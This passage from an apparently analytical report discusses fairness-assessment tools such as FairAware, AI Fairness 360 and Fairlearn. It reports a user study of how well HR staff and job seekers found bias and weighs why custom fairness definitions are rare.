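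FairAware reports four measures. Two are the impact ratio and consistency, covered in earlier sections. The third, "what-if fairness", is like Themis's causal score and shows how often a recommendation would change if a sensitive attribute were different. The fourth, "group balance", is a group's rate of recommendations minus the average rate.

Group balance is a form of statistical parity, but its values differ from those in AI Fairness 360 because it compares a group's rate with the average rate. For the university, the average admission rate is 0.425, so the group balance for women would be 0.35 − 0.425 = −0.075, half the usual difference of −0.15. Someone who applied the same tolerance in both tools would therefore be twice as lenient in FairAware.

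The dashboard also rescales the four measures and combines them into an overall fairness score, using weights that the user can change. With equal weights, scores of 40%, 95%, 95% and 95% would average 81%, so a user who looked only at the overall score could miss a serious problem with one measure.

In the main test, participants chose an attribute, such as age, and named the group that faced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, 14 answered incorrectly, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). The 60% success rate is encouraging but not outstanding, because anyone who chose an attribute with only two values had a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

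Understanding was weaker, with a median score of 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after them on a test of how the dashboard worked. Neither score predicted who would find the disadvantaged group. This makes sense because FairAware shows the worst-scoring groups at a glance in traffic-light colours, so users can point to one without knowing what the numbers mean. People who spent longer on the tasks did better. Successful participants were also younger, although time was the only significant predictor according to the paper's abstract.

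Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Those who felt familiar with fairness measures were much more likely to believe they understood the dashboard, but did hardly any better on the test. HR employees did no better than job seekers, and HR employees with more years of experience were not clearly better at finding the bias. An organisation therefore can't assume that its most confident or experienced reviewer is reading the numbers correctly.

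The test score also warrants some caution, because about 72% of the points involved the overall fairness score, which is specific to FairAware, and only 16% directly tested the definitions of the measures. Someone who understood statistical parity but not the weighting could get a low mark. Participants in the credit study averaged 89% on a different test of fairness concepts, but that test was multiple choice and came after a long session with researchers in the room. The gap may be due as much to differences in the tests and the amount of help as to differences between the participants.

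Even specialists can easily misread these measures. In their discussion, Verheyden and colleagues warn that people might wrongly take a high impact ratio as a sign of fairness. But by their own definition a high ratio is a sign of fairness, because a ratio near 1 means that the group gets recommendations almost as often as the most favoured group. A label such as "closer to 1 is fairer" next to each result would help specialists too.

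Participants in the interviews and feedback sessions that shaped FairAware repeatedly asked to run their own queries, which is some evidence of what people in the field want. The developers therefore let users choose any of the seven attributes, redraw the age ranges, decide how many months count as an employment gap and change the weights. These options mostly concern groups and priorities, and users cannot add to the four existing measures.

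Participants in the main study tried the page for redrawing groups and changing weights. Fourteen called it one of the most helpful parts of the dashboard, and 11 called it one of the least helpful. Some of those 11 said they had not yet understood the measures well enough to adjust them. Custom settings are probably more useful after people have seen a few results.

### Why custom definitions are rare

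Low demand is the explanation with the most direct support, at least for organisations. Most of the practitioners in the 2025 interviews left fairness out when it competed with other goals, and few used any fairness measure. A team that doesn't measure statistical parity is unlikely to ask for something more specialised. But the interviews show low demand for fairness assessment in general, which doesn't mean that teams already assessing fairness are satisfied with the standard definitions. The complaints from 2021 suggest that some are not.

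Demand also depends on whom researchers ask. Participants in the credit study used the freedom to choose their own groups and rules, and HR staff asked for control over FairAware's groups. Neither the participants nor the HR staff decide which features a software company builds or whether a bank spends time on an assessment. These findings suggest that many people have their own ideas of fairness, but the studies did not test whether they would want to spend an hour and a half formalising them without payment.

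Missing expertise is an obstacle to using the tools well. The low scores on the FairAware test support this, and the practitioners who relied on accuracy may not all have known what it leaves out. But missing expertise explains less well what the tools themselves lack. The developers of AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn know plenty about fairness, but their libraries still have no place to record why a user chose a group. The credit study suggests that people can supply ideas about fairness if someone else helps with the formulas, which is a reason to build better support for custom definitions.

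There is good evidence that developers abandon many tools. This may explain the shortage of custom definitions, but that is conjecture, because Mim and colleagues did not compare what active and inactive tools let users define. Fairlearn is a counterexample, since it lacks a domain bias model even though it has stayed active and accepts almost any function as a measure. Maintenance probably matters more for whether a good idea survives. If a researcher publishes a tool for custom definitions and stops working on it after two years, few organisations will have had time to adopt it.

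The remaining possibility is that users rarely define fairness for themselves because the tools do not prompt them to. This fits the credit study, in which participants named unskilled workers and people over 65 after researchers asked what fairness meant to them. It also fits a typical library, where the user first has to provide a column name. However, participants in the credit study also had expert help and a purpose-built prototype. No study described here separates the effects of these from the effect of being asked, so this explanation is promising but still conjecture.

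Custom definitions may also be more common than they appear, because researchers have difficulty finding agreements made in meetings or formulas built from counts.

A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of prompting. Researchers could give teams the same admissions data and the same library, and have a randomly chosen half first fill in a short form asking who might be wronged, by what outcome, and why. If those teams chose different groups or measures from the others, the lack of such questions in the toolkits would at least partly explain what users usually choose. If both halves computed only the statistical parity difference for gender, adding a field for custom definitions would probably change very little.
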